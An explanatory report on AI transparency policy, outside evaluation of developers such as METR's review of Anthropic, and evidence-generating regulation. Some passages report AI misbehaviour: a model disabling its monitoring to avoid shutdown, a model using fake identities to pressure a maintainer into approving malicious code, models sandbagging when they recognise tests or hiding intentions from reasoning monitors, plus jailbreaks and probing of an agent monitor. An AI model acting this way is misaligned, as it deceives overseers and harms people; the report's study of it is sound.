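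One of the 2026 findings depends less on how companies are graded. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. About a year earlier, in June 2025, the California working group had said that only time would tell whether companies would live up to such declarations.

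A developer may have good reasons to revise its safety framework, such as learning that a threshold that seemed sensible in 2024 measures the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues, who also found some weakened commitments, noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them. Revisions also make it inadequate to check companies only against their own rules, because a developer can rewrite an inconvenient commitment and then pass any test of whether it does what it says.

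Public scrutiny also becomes harder if companies share information only in private. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, warned in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor disclosure "behind closed doors". According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the nonprofit's researchers reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers had reported on the effects of their models after release, including how people used them and what had gone wrong. They found uneven progress. A regulator may be able to work with private reports, but the journalists, academics and citizens whom the California group had counted on to notice problems cannot see them.

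### The "zero trust" alternative

Some critics of the industry would draw a different conclusion from this record. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, published a framework called *Zero Trust AI Governance* with Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every user and device, even those already inside it.

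The framework has three principles. Governments should first vigorously enforce existing laws, they should adopt clear rules that are easy to administer, and companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful at every stage, from development to use. The coalition thought it was a mistake to depend on companies' goodwill, or to leave harmed users and underfunded agencies to prove that something had gone wrong. It saw the voluntary approach as a way for the largest companies to delay real limits on what they do.

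AI Now developed the comparison with medicines in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so it has a strong reason to run trials and hand over the results. On this view, requiring approval before sale keeps bad products off the market and also produces knowledge that no one would otherwise have paid for. The California group hoped disclosure would produce the same kind of knowledge.

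The two approaches differ in what happens when no one knows whether a model is safe. Under "trust but verify", the developer publishes what it knows and may release the model, and outsiders then look for mistakes. Under "zero trust", the developer must make the case that the model is safe before releasing it.

Bommasani and colleagues did not discuss the proposal by name, but their report supports several objections to it. A drug trial tests one product for a stated purpose against agreed measures of success. A foundation model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never planned, and the methods for testing it are immature. An agency that demanded proof would have to either accept weak evidence, which could reassure the public without good reason, or reject almost every model. The report also warned against burdensome rules that favor established companies, and Google could survive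 a long approval process more easily than a startup could. Some harms appear only when many people use a product, so even a strict review before release would not replace later monitoring.

Supporters of "zero trust" can answer that weak tests are a reason to wait. They can also point to American pesticide regulation, which the working group praised for protecting the public while supporting farmers. A company generally has to register a pesticide with the government before selling it, but the system allows conditional registrations and emergency exemptions, so putting the burden of proof on the seller doesn't have to halt an industry. However, regulators have established toxicity tests for pesticides, and no tests for frontier models are as reliable.

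The group suggested that a developer might be exempted from some mandatory incident reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This was the closest the group came to rewarding proof before release. It also wanted more openness about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case puts some of the burden of proof on the developer, but the group did not propose requiring a regulator to accept one before a model could be released.

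If a government had required risk tests that outsiders could repeat as part of a strict burden of proof, only IBM's model among the 13 in the 2025 transparency index would have met that requirement. Advocates of "zero trust" could argue that the other models should not have been on sale. The California group would have had to weigh the lost benefits in medicine, science and education against dangers that nobody could yet measure well. The two sides disagree more about whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one than about whether companies should be believed.

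## What counts as an independent check on a developer's claims?

Someone has to check the evidence whether a developer must prove that its model is safe before release or only publish what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues distinguished evaluators by their ties to the developer. First-party evaluators are the developer's own employees, second-party evaluators are contractors it hires, and third-party evaluators neither work for the developer nor have a contract with it.

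The group said third-party evaluation offers scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to test models for risks, far more than any company has on staff or hires for the purpose. They also come from a wider range of backgrounds, institutions and disciplines, which helps because developers' employees are often very different from the people AI harms most. They have less reason to soften their findings because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

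Scale and diversity help most with finding dangers that nobody had thought to look for, and much less with confirming what a developer did, which usually requires access to its records. People tend to get that access through an agreement with the developer, which makes them less independent.

### What an outside evaluator needs

Released models are usually easy to access. Anyone can send requests to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), and anyone can download models such as Meta's Llama 3.3. Bommasani and colleagues therefore saw permission as the main obstacle. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw may lose her account or face legal action.

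In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith. The working group compared it to the protection cybersecurity testers already have. A safe harbor would cost a state little money, but on its own it gives researchers no more access than customers have. It would also need rules about which models researchers may test and how much notice they must give the developer before publishing, because criminals could also use a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

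Evaluators also need to be free to publish, because a tester who has signed away the right to discuss a problem can report it only to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know whether a developer had paid its outside testers and whether it had restricted what they could disclose.

People other than the developer often need to hear about a flaw. If an image model readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data should look for real images of abuse in that data, and companies that have built products on the model should check those products. Models from different developers can also share a weakness, so a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around one language model's safeguards, may work on many others. The group wanted a system for passing such findings to everyone who might need to act on them, and thought the same system could carry reports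 of harmful incidents.

A company can say that outsiders tested its model whether they spent a weekend with the public version or two months with internal records, so the group wanted to know how much time and access evaluators had. Evaluators with enough of both can still run a poor test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

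### When the public should not see everything

Bommasani and colleagues generally favored publishing information, but they thought a government agency or a certified auditor was sometimes a better audience. If an evaluator finds a specific vulnerability, the people who can fix it should hear about it first. Companies may also have commercially sensitive information that they can't easily publish but can give to the government at little risk, if the government keeps it secure.

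Private evaluators also have to keep developers' confidential information secure, because an organization that holds secrets from several rival developers is an attractive target. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

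Confidential disclosure also requires the public to trust the auditor, even if it no longer has to trust the developer. How much that helps depends on who the auditor is and what it can say about the evidence it saw.

Whistleblowers and users can supply information without the developer's cooperation. Employees are more likely to speak up if the law protects them from retaliation. Bommasani and colleagues noted that such protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most foundation models. They added that lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect contractors. They also proposed requiring developers to report harmful incidents after release and allowing users to report them too. They advised starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports would not obscure serious ones. Studies of vaccine reaction reporting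 suggest that even mandatory systems can miss many cases, so user reports are a useful check on developers that fail to report.

### One claim, several checks

Suppose a developer's own safety framework sets a danger threshold for how much a model can help novices make a biological weapon. The developer announces that its new model falls below that threshold. It has run its tests, written up the results and scheduled the release.

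| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of methods and results | A badly designed test, or a conclusion that the results do not support | Bad results that the developer left out |
| Independent researchers using the released model | Dangerous answers that the developer's testers failed to get | What the model can do without its safeguards, and what happened before release |
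| Evaluators with access inside the company | Unpublished results, unreleased models and disagreement among staff | Anything the company withholds or the evaluators have no time to find |
| A government agency or testing institute | Dangerous abilities that are too sensitive to discuss in public | Records that it has no power to demand |
| Whistleblowers | A test that the company skipped, or a warning that managers ignored | Problems that employees have not noticed or are afraid to report |
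| Incident reports | Harm that the tests did not predict | Near misses that nobody reports, and harm that nobody traces to the model |

These checks often come too late to prevent harm. Independent researchers usually can't start until the model is released, and incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Before release, the developer controls who has access to the model. A whistleblower might speak up in time, but no one can rely on that happening.

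All of these checks also take the threshold as given, although the developer chose it and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Within three months, METR had checked Anthropic's claims about such research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research could help produce more capable AI, which could speed up the research further and leave people little time to find and fix dangers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of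 the increase, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing most of the code for the company's products.

METR's staff were already at Anthropic, under an arrangement described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.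 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

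Outsiders could have reached a different conclusion from public information alone. Mowshowitz pointed out that the released models were consistent with progress jumping once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continuing at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or the company might tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

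### What the August report left out

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

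The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but understated how close the company was to the threshold and how unsure it was of being below it. METR found this by reading Anthropic's internal documents, and no test of a released model could have exposed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Writing for herself on 6 November, she was more definite, arguing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met that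 threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

The word "expects" makes a threshold like this hard to verify, because an outsider would have to see the company's forecasts and the reasons for them. There is a good reason to include the word, though, since it allows a company to take precautions before a dangerous model exists.

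### What Anthropic redacted

METR saw forecasts but could not describe them publicly. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted evidence.

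Anthropic told METR that it had cut confidential details because they might help rival companies move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. Cutting the details would also help Anthropic stay ahead of its competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

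Publishing everything would have let other experts debate the redacted evidence, though it might not have settled the matter. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz wished that Anthropic had redacted less but accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He wanted Congress to obtain the full version, which would fit the California group's view that governments can receive commercially sensitive information that companies can't easily publish.

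Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Partway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but an auditor with legal authority could have insisted on the check.

### How evaluators' terms are changing

Even these terms were better for METR than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor edits that changed no conclusions.

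On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what they publish. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

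Other developers have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions as extensive as those in the November assessment are therefore not inevitable, though the pilot dealt with a different subject.

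Later in the year, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but that METR had not verified this.

### Government testing and standards for auditors

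Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, also tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but it may still depend on their willingness to give it early access unless the law requires them to.

A more recent British test shows why such work needs well-equipped institutions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that during a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. A test has to be realistic to reveal this kind of behavior, but testers have to contain the model more carefully as the test becomes more realistic. Few of the thousands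 of volunteers whom the California group hoped to protect could contain a model that carefully at home.

A standard for auditing frontier AI would have to specify who is qualified to audit. Anthropic proposed that evaluators should have expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong. They should also hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but a company that writes them also decides who meets them, which in most professions is the job of a regulator or professional body.

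The standard would also have to specify what an auditor is judging. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer one approach, because they judge the quality of the evidence separately from the truth of the conclusion. In its May 2026 review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report had not shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An audit that gave only a pass or a fail would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's case.

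An auditor could also judge whether a developer is withholding too much from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring, but that METR had not assessed whether leaving it out was appropriate. If auditors regularly gave an opinion on this, companies would have to justify withholding evidence to someone who had seen it.

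### Evaluators who depend on the developer

METR doesn't fit neatly into the California group's categories. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, so it was not an ordinary contractor. But its terms gave Anthropic control over much of what it could publish, and the group had valued third parties partly because they lack such ties.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research center with some of them. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

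METR's later work answers part of this criticism. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR publicly criticized Anthropic's report and pointed out the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also doesn't seem short of money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026.

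The point about authority is harder to answer. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs a company's invitation has a reason to be tactful even if it is unpaid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report.

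### Too few evaluators and uncertain measurements

The work also falls on very few people. Two and a half full-time staff had eleven weeks to understand research at one of the world's leading AI companies. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, and says on its website that it partners with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. When developers and governments turn to the same organization, a blind spot in its methods can affect many assessments at once. The scale and diversity that the California group wanted from outside researchers would reduce this risk if more of them had access. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November that California would need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

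More evaluators would still have trouble measuring progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, while METR's confidence interval for its main public measure ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Even a perfectly independent auditor could not tell from that result whether the company had crossed the threshold. The tests were also becoming less informative because Anthropic's models already scored near the maximum on many of them. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

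Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, and might then behave more carefully than in ordinary use or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Access and independence do not solve this, because a developer's own testers can be fooled in the same way. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of the model cheating. But OpenAI's own research, which Bommasani and colleagues cited, suggests that models may learn to hide their intentions if developers monitor this reasoning during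 training, so evaluators who rely on it need to know how the model was trained. METR relied on OpenAI for this part of the evaluation, asking it to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

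## How were disclosure and verification meant to produce evidence for later policy?

The working group wanted developers to disclose information, and outsiders to check it, partly so that lawmakers could make better decisions later. It called this "evidence-generating policy", whose first purpose is to produce information for later decisions. The idea responds to the evidence dilemma, in which a government may choose a bad rule if it acts early but may act too late if it waits for proof.

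### The evidence dilemma a year later

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept the previous edition's dilemma but made the risk of acting early sound worse. The previous edition had warned that early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". The new one warns that they might do harm and that governments might entrench them. A mistaken rule is worse if companies have spent years organizing themselves around it than if a legislature can easily repeal it.

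Bengio and colleagues traced the dilemma to two causes. The first is that the science is immature, so researchers can't reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer, and tests before release don't reliably predict what will happen in use. The second is that developers keep some of what they know private, which a disclosure law can quickly make public. Such a law helps less with the first cause because developers can't disclose what they don't know, although disclosure can give more researchers something to study.

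Some problems would remain even if the evidence were good. For example, a company may spend too little on preventing fake intimate images because much of the harm falls on the victims rather than the company. Governments may also act too slowly, since the best systems get much better from month to month and major legislation usually takes years.

By early 2026, China, the European Union and the United States had begun adopting measures to produce evidence faster, including safety evaluations, published safety protocols, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too soon to know how useful these would be in practice. Their account is not fully independent of California's, because Bommasani and Singer, the lead writers of the California report, belonged to the writing group for the 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report. So did Stephen Casper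 of MIT, whose work the California group had cited.

### Evidence-based and evidence-generating policy

Evidence-based policy, the older idea, means that decision-makers choose according to the best evidence available, which in medicine has often come from randomized trials. Evidence-generating policy is worth adopting for what people will learn from it. For example, a seat belt requirement is evidence-based if crash data support it, while requiring carmakers to report crashes generates evidence, even if nobody yet knows what the reports will show.

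Some people who commented on the California draft found the two ideas confusing, which is understandable because several members of the group had recently used the older idea to argue for caution. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, and that significant legislation without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. It also supported more transparency, but argued that important questions, such as which companies a rule should cover, needed further study. The article appeared on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto of SB 1047, and its 17 authors included Li and three of the group's future senior advisors.

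Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof can be self-defeating, because a government that postpones transparency rules for lack of evidence makes that evidence harder to get. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accepted that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argued that it is a reason to adopt process regulation.

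"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence without assuming that any particular danger is real. These include registering models with the government, having developers and third parties assess risks, monitoring models after release and reporting incidents. In the paper's February 2025 comparison, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

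The California group cited Casper and colleagues alongside a successor to the 2024 article. All three of the group's leaders had helped write the successor, which focused much more on how policy can speed up evidence production. Bommasani and colleagues then recommended improving transparency immediately, even where nobody had firmly established what harm AI would cause. Their recommendations on disclosure do not include the high standard of proof from 2024.

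### A legal duty to disclose

Disclosure would still be mandatory under this approach. Food labeling laws require a company to print nutrition facts but don't dictate its recipes. Similarly, the law could require a developer to publish its risk assessments without specifying how safe a model must be or which safeguards it needs. SB 1047, by contrast, would have set a general standard of reasonable care from the start.

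One practical reason Casper and colleagues gave for requiring companies to document risks is that companies may otherwise avoid writing down what they know. They quoted published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help an opposing lawyer in court. A company that follows such advice keeps fewer records, so a duty to assess and document risks creates evidence that might otherwise never exist. The duty may also make the company more careful, because a court or a journalist could later compare what it knew with what it did.

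The First Amendment limits what a state can require companies to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues explained that American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A rule requiring test results would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one requiring a company's opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe. Limiting disclosure to facts could exclude some useful evidence, since any serious risk assessment includes judgments as well as measurements.

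### From an information gap to a new rule

The group's recommendations fit together in five steps, though the group did not describe its method as a single procedure. The steps are easiest to follow with an example from the group's concerns, the lack of information about how people use foundation models.

1. Lawmakers find a gap in what they know. The group pointed to developers' low scores in the 2024 transparency index for disclosing their models' effects after release.
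2. They require the people who have the information to publish it. The group suggested periodic reports from companies that host models, because these companies can count downloads, queries or users. The developer of an openly available model often can't.
3. Outsiders check the reports. A government agency could compare them with its own market research, which Britain's competition regulator had begun to explore.
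4. Officials analyze the results according to a plan that they have already announced. They might look for models that many hospitals or employers have come to depend on.
5. Lawmakers revise a threshold, a standard or a rule. They could place stricter duties on the most widely used models, much as the European Union does for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

Evidence from disclosure and verification would let lawmakers set a better threshold than training compute. They could not have set it sensibly at the start because they didn't have the data.

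Some existing laws allow for this kind of revision. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators can also consider other measures, including its number of users. A scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models that these measures don't identify. California has amended its law on data breaches several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

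The group wanted incident reporting to develop in a similar way. Officials would regularly review the reports for unexpected dangers, and the agency in charge might have the power to expand the initial list of harms without a new law.

The fourth step needs staff and money. The federal system for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. The group thought the system's benefits would probably far exceed its cost, but a state would learn very little from the reports it collected if it paid nobody to study them.

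Later analysis and lawmaking depend on verification. If developers leave out their worst results, even a careful analyst will reach the wrong conclusion, and lawmakers may relax a rule they should have tightened.

### What counts as evidence

The group wanted lawmakers to use other evidence besides company disclosures. AI evaluation is too immature to offer anything like medical trials, so Bommasani and colleagues accepted other forms of systematic analysis. These included historical comparisons, modeling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

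The report's longest historical case about early warnings is the internet, which its first designers built for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were writing about poor computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, later known as the Morris worm, to count the machines on the network. The student lost control of it, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Many of the underlying weaknesses survived because engineers had already built so much on the original design. The episode is good evidence that safety is harder to add later, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI disaster is.

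For modeling, the group cited the Stern Review, a study of climate change that the British government published in 2006. The review estimated that failing to act could cost 5% of economic output every year, and perhaps as much as 20%, while reducing emissions would cost about 1%. Such estimates let a government compare the costs of acting and waiting before most of the damage has happened, though they depend heavily on assumptions about the distant future.

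Adversarial tests provide direct evidence about AI models. In one test the group cited, testers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. The group did not think results like this showed an immediate danger. Such tests show that a model is capable of the behavior, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

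The group also advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology, such as a search engine. This is sensible, because a model that repeats what is in any library adds little danger. But the idea can also be used to demand proof before any new regulation. Casper and colleagues quoted Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks. The California group instead treated this uncertainty as a reason to start collecting information.

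### When is it worth gathering evidence first?

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs 10 units and has a 20% chance of proving necessary. If it is necessary, it prevents 100 units of harm. Otherwise, it achieves nothing. If the state mandates the safeguard now, the expected net benefit is 20% of 100 minus the cost of 10, or 10 units.

The state could instead require disclosure first, at a cost of 1, and mandate the safeguard only if the disclosures show it is necessary. The delay loses 10% of the benefit, so the safeguard would then prevent harm of 90.

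| Policy | Calculation | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate the safeguard now | 0.2 × 100 − 10 | 10 |
| Disclose first, and always discover the need | 0.2 × (90 − 10) − 1 | 15 |
| Disclose first, and discover the need half the time | 0.1 × (90 − 10) − 1 | 7 |

If disclosure always reveals whether the safeguard is needed, it is the better policy. On average, the state saves 8 by not paying for a useless safeguard, which is more than the combined 3 it loses through delay (2) and spends on disclosure (1).

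If developers' unverified reports reveal only half the cases, the state would do better to mandate the safeguard immediately. Disclosure has to reveal about 69% of the cases to match the mandate. Verification that raised the share revealed from half to all would add 8 to the expected benefit. It would be worth paying up to 5 for that verification, but at a higher price the immediate mandate would be better.

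Speed matters as well. Even with perfect detection, disclosing first stops beating the mandate once the delay loses more than 35% of the benefit.

The answer is less sensitive to the chance that the safeguard is necessary. With perfect detection and the other numbers unchanged, disclosing first beats both the mandate and doing nothing whenever that chance is between about 1% and 45%. Someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% could therefore support the same disclosure law, which is a large part of the approach's appeal when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

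The example leaves out many things, most importantly irreversible harm. It assumes that delay loses a modest, predictable share of the benefit, but a catastrophe during the wait could cause damage that no later rule would repair. The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the safeguard would prevent harm of 1,000 instead of 100, mandating it now is worth 190, while disclosing first is worth only 177 even with perfect detection. When the possible harm is very large, losing a tenth of the protection is worse than occasionally requiring an unnecessary safeguard.

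Other factors omitted here favor disclosure. Disclosure alone may make companies more careful, and a state that knows more is less likely to mandate the wrong safeguard. False alarms would weaken the case for disclosure. A state can also require both disclosure and a safeguard, which may be sensible when the safeguard is cheap.

The calculation also assumes that lawmakers act once they learn of the need. If they act only half the time, disclosing first is worth 7 even if the reports are perfect, the same as if lawmakers always acted but the reports revealed the need only half the time.

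### The objection that more evidence means more delay

Critics of evidence-based policy have most reason to doubt the political assumption. Casper and colleagues described how industries had called for more research to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. There are always more questions to ask, so an opponent of regulation can always say the evidence is incomplete. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped his company use this tactic. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

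Casper and colleagues suspected that commercial interests might be influencing the AI debate too. They criticized the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors, including World Labs cofounder Li, had ties to AI or technology businesses. Li and her coauthors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations. Casper and colleagues also cautioned against assuming that everyone who wants evidence-based AI policy has the same motives. The business ties don't show that the article's argument was wrong, but they give readers a reason to ask what evidence would be enough.

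The California group agreed that governments can't wait indefinitely, a lesson it drew from the histories of the internet and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the federal government did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after opposition from the auto industry. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that society had only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI. They were not sure that the people most worried about AI were right, but wrote that if they were, inaction would be extremely harmful.

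The report also takes a broad view of evidence that includes predictions and simulations, so nobody can dismiss a danger just because it hasn't happened yet. This differs from the most cautious version of evidence-based policy, under which a state might have to wait for the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

These replies make a strong case for requiring disclosure now but give less guidance on when a state should go further. If the opportunity to act is closing, someone could reasonably want safety standards immediately as well. A legislator who accepts predictions as evidence still has to decide how convincing a prediction must be to justify an expensive rule.

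People who fear too much regulation worry that disclosure rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answered that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not avoid learning about the products its people use.

### The people who hold the evidence

Using disclosures as evidence for later policy may satisfy voters, but developers could see it as a warning. If bad test results may lead to stricter rules, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly or describe the results vaguely. This incentive grows as lawmakers take disclosures more seriously.

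When disclosure is voluntary, companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the incident, so researchers could not learn which technical and management decisions had caused it. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the lessons might have helped other developers.

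The California group meant to guard against selective disclosure mainly by drawing on whistleblowers, outside researchers and users as well as developers' own reports. It also hoped that public comparisons with competitors and the prospect of fewer lawsuits would give companies a reason to cooperate.

These incentives work best for companies that expect to compare well. A company that has just discovered a serious problem may gain little from publishing it and could lose customers. Penalties for false or missing reports could give it a different reason to be honest. Casper and colleagues proposed another incentive, letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. A developer that had done much less testing than the rest of the industry would find it harder to claim that nobody could have known about the danger.

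### "Transparency washing" and the missing trigger

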